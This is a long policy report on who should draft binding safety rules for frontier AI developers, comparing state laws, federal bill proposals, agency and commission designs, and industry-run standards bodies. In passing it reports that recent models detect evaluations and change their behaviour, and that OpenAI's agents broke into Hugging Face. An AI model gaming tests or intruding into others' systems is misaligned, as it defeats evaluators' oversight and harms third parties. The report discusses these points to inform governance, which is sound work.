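# Who should write binding safety rules for frontier AI developers, and how a drafting body is built, dissolved and followed up

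## What drafting a binding rule involves, and what makes the drafters legitimate

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At first, each company wrote and published its own safety policies and could change them at will. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed binding rules for these companies, meaning requirements whose breach has legal consequences. The group that writes the text of such rules is the drafting body. It may be a parliamentary committee, an agency's staff, an industry association or a panel that exists only for this purpose. How to put a drafting body together, and how to tell whether its work deserves obedience, are old problems in regulation and constitution-making. They are harder for AI because so much of the knowledge is held by the firms that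 have to obey the rules, and most of the people who know enough to write them well have worked for these firms, taken their money, or hope for a job there.

### Four jobs

A binding rule involves four jobs: drafting the text, adopting it as law, enforcing it by investigating and seeking penalties, and verifying compliance by looking at what a company actually does. The drafter usually leaves adoption to someone else. Calling a body a "regulator" tends to obscure which of these jobs it does. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 involves a different body for nearly every job. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the General Assembly passed the Act, the state's emergency management agency administers it, the attorney general enforces it, and from 2028 independent auditors will check each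 year whether the largest developers comply.

Responsibility for drafting is harder to assign. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station My Rewind 93.5, traces late amendments to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the emergency agency and Anthropic. Those amendments dealt with who may serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors protect proprietary information. Anthropic, which will presumably have to undergo these audits, influenced the clause even though it has no vote in the Assembly and no part in enforcement.

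California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows the same separation. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy organisations Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source", the local term for whoever brings a proposal to a legislator. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave the amended bill its final approval by 29 votes to 8. Without that vote the text would have bound nobody. But legislators voting at the end mostly choose between a finished text and no text, so the earlier, less visible work on the text matters a great deal.

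### One requirement, from principle to test protocol

Almost every proposal requires, in some form, that a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with making a biological weapon, before releasing it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places safety requirements on a spectrum from principles, which set a goal and let the company work out how to reach it, to rules, which prescribe or forbid a particular behaviour. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they shift part of the responsibility onto the company. The best point on the spectrum can change. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, once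 it was clear that the requirements burdened the industry without preventing major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

The testing requirement, stated only as a principle, might read "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Whoever drafts that sentence has very little power, since no company would admit to disagreeing with it.

The drafter of a statute decides which companies the duty covers, what the penalty for a breach is, and who fills in the details. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Before or at release, the company must also publish summaries of its assessments under that framework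 and their results. California therefore imposes the testing duty indirectly, by requiring the company to follow its own framework, and the company chooses the tests and thresholds. On the wording alone, a developer with undemanding thresholds could comply in full. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

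Below the statute, an agency can write regulations, which might list the capabilities to test for, set how often to test, or require outside testers. California makes little use of this level. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to the state's, and its Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year. Neither power lets the agency prescribe a test.

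Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the European committees CEN and CENELEC write technical standards, which rank below regulation. Standards are voluntary in name, but in the EU a company that follows one from an officially appointed body gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it has met the legal requirement behind the standard. An unelected committee can therefore settle what the law requires in practice.

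Last comes the test protocol, which fixes the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. Much turns on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can really do through prompting, extra software or further training. Schuett and colleagues note that elicitation can significantly raise the capabilities that testers observe, so the same model can pass a lazy protocol and fail a thorough one. The drafter also has to allow for models that recognise a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites evidence that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which resembles the trick in Volkswagen's diesel scandal, where software recognised the official emissions test. (Volkswagen's engineers put that software there on purpose. A model may need no such help.)

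The drafter of the top-level rule decides who must test, but the test results depend largely on whoever writes the detailed rules beneath it, which under SB 53 is the developer.

This arrangement has a serious defence. Schuett and colleagues propose four questions for choosing who should specify a requirement:

- How much expertise and information does each candidate have?
- How often will the text need updating, and how hard is that?
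- How well do the candidate's incentives match the aim of the rule?
- Can someone higher up oversee the candidate, or take the task back?

They conclude that statutes, regulations and standards for dangerous-capability tests should all stay abstract for now, because the companies have the best technical staff and know which techniques work on their own models. But they conclude that reporting duties should be specific, because companies have reasons to withhold information, and governments know roughly what information they want, so a regulator can draft the requirement in detail.

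Their advice assumes that developers know the most about safety practice, but also that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. These assumptions are in tension, and close oversight by regulators and third parties of how companies apply the principles reconciles them. California adopted the abstract duty without much of the oversight. A developer there must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but may involve none. Illinois comes closer to the advice. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, however, its auditors will check compliance with the Act's framework requirements, which probably does not include checking whether the company set its thresholds in the right place.

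The assumption that government is ignorant has also become less accurate since 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Officials who have run such tests could help write a protocol. The agreements are voluntary, though, so the officials' access depends on the companies' goodwill.

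### Three tests of legitimacy

A drafting body is legitimate, roughly, when the people bound by its rules have good reason to accept them even if they would have preferred different ones. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the say people have in a decision, usually through representatives, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision deals with their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, accountable and even-handed.

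Applied to drafters, these become three tests. Authority and representation depend on who empowered the drafters and for whom they speak. Fairness of procedure depends on whether the people affected could see drafts, object and get an answer, and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Quality of result depends on whether the rule reduces the danger it addresses at a tolerable cost, and whether anyone can enforce it.

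Authority, procedure and results can support different judgments of a drafting body's legitimacy, as the history of one clause in SB 53 shows. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before sending the bill to the governor. Their authority was sound, since they were elected. The procedure was more mixed. Successive versions of the bill were public, but following late amendments takes staff and money, and CSIS treats the episode as a sign of how fragile such clauses are when industry opposes them. Whether the result was good depends on whether one trusts self-assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, holds that companies should not "grade their own homework". If he is right, legislators with a strong claim to authority weakened the rule by removing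 the clause.

Drafters can also produce a good rule without having the authority to write it. A developer's own engineers, for example, might write the best test in existence even though nobody outside the company would have asked them to. In Scharpf's scheme, good results can make up for some lack of authority. According to Schmidt, a fair procedure cannot make up for missing authority or a bad result, but a corrupt or biased one casts doubt on both the drafters' authority and their results.

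Judging drafters by how well their rule works is also difficult for frontier AI. Nobody can do it on the day the drafters finish, and because the harms are very large but rare, a useless rule may look successful for years. In the meantime, people judging a drafting body will rely more on its authority and procedure than they would if the rule were a speed limit.

Under Rost's stricter standard, a decision is legitimate only if the people bound by it can follow and could accept the reasons for it. That is a problem for technical rules, since a legislature can authorise a protocol that none of its members understands. The protocol's authority is then real but weak. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that legitimacy was under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct or halt a system. The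 ratings are his own judgment, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. A rule that companies like is not an example of capture if it also serves the public.

Companies can capture a drafting body without bribery, because a drafter who cannot run the tests has to ask them what is feasible, and they choose which facts to offer. If they answer that a requirement is unworkable, the drafter often has no way to check. Schuett and colleagues contrast this with nuclear power, which the American military developed first, so regulators started out knowing more than the industry. In AI, the knowledge began in the companies and has mostly stayed there. CSIS observes that only a handful of firms can keep advancing the frontier, and that largely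 the same ones (Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) have given input on every frontier AI framework it compared.

The record so far is consistent with industry capture of rule-writing but does not prove it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required the use of third-party evaluators, but lost that requirement after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". California's more demanding SB 1047 met heavy industry pushback, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Across the states, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what companies already do. This could mean that industry got its way, or that legislators declined to mandate untried methods, which is roughly what Schuett and colleagues advised. Illinois offers some help in deciding between these readings because its audit requirement survived, which counts against any claim that such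 a clause could not pass. Nobody can know whether the requirement works before the audits begin in 2028.

Excluding the companies would guard against capture, but drafters without the relevant knowledge tend to write rules that miss the danger or burden companies needlessly. Such rules also fail the test of result, though in a different way. Conflict-of-interest rules are one way to draw on the companies' knowledge without letting them write the rules. Other organised interests also take part in drafting. CSIS notes that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the EU Code and the state bills, some of them with money from the same philanthropic funders. That falls outside the definition of capture, but it bears on whom the drafters speak for.

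### The laws in force in December 2026

Four laws bind frontier developers or soon will. The state laws share a template, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Status | Duty on testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force. The strictest tier covers models of at least 10²⁵ operations and any that the European AI Office designates | Evaluate the model, internally or externally; assess and reduce risks |
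| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; outside evaluation optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | Largely as in California, plus a yearly independent audit |

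The California date follows National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025); CSIS puts it a year later, apparently in error.

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband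 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) found no full text ten days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with a Republican in the White House, the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

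Whoever drafts a federal standard may also change what developers must do under state law, because all three state laws let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois accepts such a standard only if it also requires third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

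## Legislatures, agencies and commissions as drafters

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so it can still choose almost anyone to write a federal standard. It could write the details itself, leave them to an agency, or appoint a commission to work them out first. By the end of 2026, politicians, scholars and advocacy groups had proposed all three, and several proposals combine them.

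### How much Congress would write itself

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) leaves most of the drafting to a Commerce Department official and the developers. As introduced, the bill would require a large developer's safety framework to cover nine subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, how it assesses its models against them, and how it secures a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would have to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Each developer would then write its own framework.

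The largest developers, roughly those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. Such an organisation is a private body with a government licence to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are good enough.

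So four groups would shape a single test for, say, bioweapons capability. Congress requires the company to have thresholds, the Under Secretary decides what a minimally acceptable framework looks like, the company picks the thresholds, and the verification organisation chooses how to judge them. Congress also requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but this is much closer to a principle than to a rule. There is no agreed method for estimating either the benefits or the risk, so whoever makes the estimates will largely decide what the law requires.

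The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which the law applies, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks smaller training runs may one day produce models as capable as today's frontier models. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the regulator adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually move to a definition based on capabilities.

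Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed six areas for legislation and leaves even more undecided. According to MeriTalk, her framework of 7 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, while government and independent experts test models continuously. NIST is an odd choice to draft a binding rule. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that it builds consensus standards and has no role as a regulator. Congress would presumably have to change that role or tell another agency to adopt what NIST writes. A third plan, from Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim, would create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

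### Which committee, and how openly

Senators also disagree about which committee should do the work. Several have jurisdiction over AI, and in the House the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). After the elections John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. He wrote that such a committee could complement the existing ones and help the Senate keep pace with the technology (Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

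Senators who stood to lose authority over AI were less supportive of the select committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, saying that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to chair committees, did not endorse the plan. Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. His office had said that he was preparing an agenda with the incoming chairs, so the existing committees will probably continue to draft AI legislation, although WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* described the question as still undecided that week.

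This dispute matters less than the argument implies. Van Hollen said his committee would not take over legislative work from the others, and Hickenlooper's letter suggests the same. A new committee of that kind would help Congress by holding hearings and building a staff that understands the subject, but other committees would still write the bills.

Congress has the strongest claim to authority of any drafter, since voters can remove its members and no other body has to delegate power to it. The fairness of its procedures varies a good deal. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could neither watch nor check the executives' claims. They also blame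 the secrecy in part for the failure of later bills. That connection is hard to establish, and Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations, but the complaint about access holds even if the bills failed for other reasons.

Obernolte and Trahan worked more openly. In June they published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and asked for comments before introducing a bill. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the sponsors followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. ARI gave the revision qualified approval in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

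Congress performs worst on speed. The 2023 forums led to a May 2024 report that recommended at least $32 billion in spending, but they didn't lead to a general safety law. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package of their own. A legislator can evidently respond to an incident within a month, but turning that response into law takes both chambers and the president, and President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation.

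A slow legislature can still write a good statute if the statute does not need frequent changes. This is another argument for keeping the statute abstract, as Schuett and colleagues advise. An abstract statute also makes it more important who writes the rules under it, which in most of the federal proposals is an agency.

### An agency with the power to make rules

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a new commission of about five members with a chair, arguing that several people deliberate better than one and bring more perspectives. It would investigate, demand reports, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. It would make rules through the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final text. Companies and others could then challenge the rules in court. Sunstein calls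 his notes tentative and is unsure whether AI companies should fund the commission or whether it should license anything.

This procedure gives outsiders more say than most legislatures do, because an agency that ignores a serious comment risks losing in court. It also takes time, and the FRONTIER Act's 180 days look optimistic for a new office that has to hire staff, draft technical requirements and answer comments from some of the richest companies in the world. After the first text is written, however, an agency can revise it every year without asking Congress.

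ARI cares more about who decides than about the shape of the agency, which could be one department or several. It says developers should have real input because they have the deepest technical expertise, but that "input is different from authorship". The regulator would draw on companies' published commitments, independent research and analysis by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would then use its own judgment. Companies' current practices would inform the minimum requirements but not limit them. If one developer showed that a stronger precaution worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

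ARI also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act's proposal that a private verification organisation assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Once enough competent private bodies exist, ARI would let them check whether a company follows its framework, but it would never let them decide whether the framework itself is adequate. ARI's position is stronger, at least where the legal standard is as vague as a balance of benefits and risks, because applying such a standard amounts to writing the rule.

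The difficulty is that government would have to know enough to overrule the companies. To build that expertise, ARI proposes that officials test models and inspect developers from the start, with dedicated funding and special hiring powers. This work would teach them things they could not learn from hearings. Congress has taken small steps in this direction. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The June discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the center over three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The $300 million total is about 3% of what a single company must spend on AI over the same period to count as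 "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal agency modeled on the aviation regulator. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June he also called for mandatory third-party testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it, so the analogy suggests that an AI agency would approve models before release, which the FRONTIER Act does not require. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on industry's expertise. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work, and after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, critics argued that it had left too much to Boeing.

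### A president who can dismiss the drafters

Sunstein would like his commission to be independent, meaning that the president could remove a member only for a good reason such as neglect of duty, but he doubts that Congress can still arrange this. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for independent agencies, except for the point that the president need not have the power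 to remove members of an agency that exercises no executive power.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept a narrow protection for the Federal Reserve because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests this exception may be unique. An AI regulator has no such tradition, and it would also investigate and punish companies, which is executive work under almost any definition.

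Drafters who can be fired at any time may write what the president wants, and a new president may want the opposite. Policy can also change quickly under the same president. In June 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then had the Commerce Department rescind them by the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act would put its chief drafter in that department and, according to BillTrack50's summary, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Presidential control may therefore produce rules that are too harsh or too lax, and developers would find it hard to plan for either.

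In the Supreme Court majority's view, presidential control makes an agency legitimate. *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own". He concluded that they must therefore answer to the president. This is a serious argument about authority, since voters choose the president and have never heard of most commissioners. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution's text and history let Congress limit the grounds for removal. The ruling settles the legal question for now, but not whether direct presidential control produces good safety rules. That depends largely on whether the greater danger is an agency that ignores the public or one that bends to an administration's short-term interests.

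As a practical remedy, Sunstein proposes that the president publicly promise to respect the members' tenure. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. It might embarrass a president who cares about keeping his word, but members of the Federal Trade Commission lost their jobs even though an Act of Congress protected their tenure.

ARI would limit what the agency can do, whoever runs it. Congress would write the risk areas into the statute so that no regulator could drop one. No revision of the standards could reduce the public's safety margin. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. These limits should work fairly well against an overbearing president but less well against an idle one, because a rule against lowering standards protects whatever level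 the first regulator sets, and a compliant regulator could set it very low.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against federal inaction. State attorneys general, whom a president cannot dismiss, could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for breaches of the transparency duties. But a suit by the federal Attorney General would block or suspend a state's suit over the same violations, so a half-hearted federal case could prevent a state from pursuing its own until the federal case ended.

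### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stifle its industry?

Sunstein begins with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of what AI lacks. Its critics claim that it stifled nuclear power and that an AI commission would stifle the AI industry.

The claim has some merit. Schuett and colleagues describe the early, detailed requirements for American nuclear power plants much as the critics do. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Commission also imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, forcing expensive changes.

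However, the dates do not fit the stronger version of the claim well. Orders for American reactors peaked in 1973, and the Commission opened in 1975. By then utilities were already cancelling plants, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. The Commission approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and the second entered service only in 2024. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, caused much of that delay. Regulation was probably one of several causes that made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build, but nobody can say with confidence how the industry would have fared under a different regulator.

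The lesson for AI is mostly about licensing. If companies need permission for each product, a regulator can stop the industry by doing nothing, and officials who fear blame for an accident have a reason to do nothing. Agency delay does much less harm when companies may proceed once they meet minimum requirements set by the regulator. The FRONTIER Act takes this second approach, since it licenses verification organisations and leaves the release of models to developers. Sunstein has not decided whether to support licensing, and the nuclear objection to his plan will be much stronger if he does.

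### A commission that advises, and one whose text takes effect

Zoë Baird, a former technology adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, thinks Congress is not ready to choose, and in October she proposed that it first set up a bipartisan commission. The members would be the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers, and independent experts. They would consider the federal government's role and capabilities, the duties of those who develop and deploy AI and how to enforce them, information sharing, and the most urgent international alliances, including agreements with China. The commission would issue an initial report within six months.

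Putting committee leaders on the commission is shrewd, because the people who would later have to pass a bill would already have argued over its contents. Giving developers seats is riskier, because they would help decide what the evidence means instead of only supplying it as witnesses. Baird does not say who would appoint the members or how they would settle disagreements, and much of the commission's legitimacy would depend on both.

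Governments often appoint commissions to put off a decision. Baird tries to avoid this by asking for some measures immediately, such as independent reviewers inside the companies, and she cites the 9/11 Commission as a case in which recommendations became law. She wanted Congress to be ready to act by spring. A commission that started the day she wrote could have reported in late April, but one that the new Congress creates in January would report in July at the earliest, and someone would still have to turn its answers into a bill.

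A commission of this kind only makes recommendations. Legislators can adopt its report, rewrite it or ignore it, and companies that lost an argument inside the commission can try again with legislative committees. Congress could still cut a clause late, as California's legislators did with SB 53. A published report makes such a change easier to notice, since anyone can compare the bill with the report.

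Congress can give a commission's text legal effect in two main ways. It can agree in advance that the text will take effect unless legislators reject it as a whole by a deadline, as it did with lists of military bases to close. Or it can let the commission issue rules itself. A commission with that power is in effect an agency, so after *Slaughter* the president could presumably dismiss its members at will. A panel that only advises probably falls within the narrow exception the Court left for bodies without executive power. In general, then, Congress can most easily protect American drafters from the president when their text isn't binding.

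The options can also be used in sequence. A commission could report in six months, Congress could pass a short statute based on the report, and an agency could fill in the detail within 180 days. On the proposers' own timetables, the commission and agency stages would take about a year in total, plus the time Congress takes to pass the statute.

| Drafter | Who appoints | Who pays | What binds | How long it takes |
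|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Voters | Taxpayers | The statute, once the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | No deadline; no general law since the forums of 2023 |
| Under Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | Secretary of Commerce | Developers' fees for registration; otherwise presumably taxpayers | Minimum requirements for developers' frameworks | 180 days from enactment, then yearly review |
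| NIST (Cantwell's framework) | An existing agency | Presumably taxpayers | Federal safety standards, if Congress gives them legal force | No date given |
| AI Regulatory Commission (Sunstein) | Presumably the president | Possibly AI companies | Regulations and emergency orders, subject to the courts | Possibly a risk report in 90 days; no date for rules |
| Federal regulator (ARI) | Depends on the agency that Congress picks | Dedicated public funding for inspections | Minimum standards, revised on a fixed cycle | No date for the first standards |
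| Congressional commission (Baird) | Left open | Left open | Nothing until Congress legislates | Six months to an initial report |

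## Industry-funded and private bodies as drafters

After *Slaughter*, almost any federal agency that drafts AI rules will answer to the president, and Congress has not passed a general AI law. A private body might avoid both problems. In the second half of 2026, the head of Google DeepMind proposed one, three developers began planning one without the government, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic circulated its own bill. As of early December, none of these had the force of law. But private bodies already write binding rules for American stockbrokers, power companies and racehorse trainers, and their history is a fairly good guide to what private rules need before they can bind a company that objects.

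### What companies bring to drafting, and what they may take from it

Companies know which precautions work on their own models, and they have already written much of what later became law. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) describes how senior executives at Microsoft write an internal AI standard, a separate office enforces it, and a review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models resemble what leading developers were already doing, but Gadinis goes too far in saying that the Act copied the companies' regime "almost intact", since it also bans some uses of AI and allows heavy fines.

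A private body can also change its text quickly, because it doesn't have to wait for Congress or follow the federal procedure for public comments. This speed matters if a framework that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns.

Companies may also comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects developers to want their models tested because testing would mark them as important. He called this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", according to the South African news site TechCentral. That is plausible for a company that sells to banks and governments, but less so for one that has fallen behind and could catch up by skipping the tests.

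The most obvious danger is that companies will write standards they already meet. For example, they might require a developer to document its tests without requiring the model to pass them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that a voluntary scheme produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He says bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries or firms that ignored their standards faced real consequences.

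A strict standard can also benefit the companies that write it by keeping competitors out. Large developers can pay for months of testing more easily than small ones. They could also write requirements that suit models running on their own computers, such as the ability to withdraw a model within an hour. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy. It would be hard to tell from the wording of such a requirement whether it protects the public, the incumbents or both.

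Private rules can also displace public ones. Wheeler fears that a process limited to companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's advisers recommended having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. Governor Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November.

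### From a supervised body to an unsupervised one

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026 and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the proposed "standards body" and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test the most capable models for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, and for deception and other risks from AI agents.

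Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States. This requirement would also cover foreign and open models, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The voluntary stage therefore matters, because companies would help design the protocol while participation is optional, and that protocol would later determine who may enter the American market. A developer that stayed away at first, or did not yet exist, would have had little influence on it. Much would also depend on who appoints the independent majority and who decides that the protocol is ready. According to TechCentral, Hassabis left enforcement and much of the board's composition unresolved.

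The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point for discussions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still preferred a federal agency that could block unsafe models. The plan appealed to all of them partly because it offered predictability. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models almost overnight, and a published protocol would have let the company test them against known criteria before release. But the proposal would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so an administration could still act outside the protocol.

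The companies' talks continued over the summer. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks were under way before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on the standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

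Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not originally want to set up a standards body without the government. A plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House then told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry first.

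The planned authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors and work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises mean in practice. It would also support outside organisations that test models before release. The working group had not agreed whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had too few resources to do the job alone.

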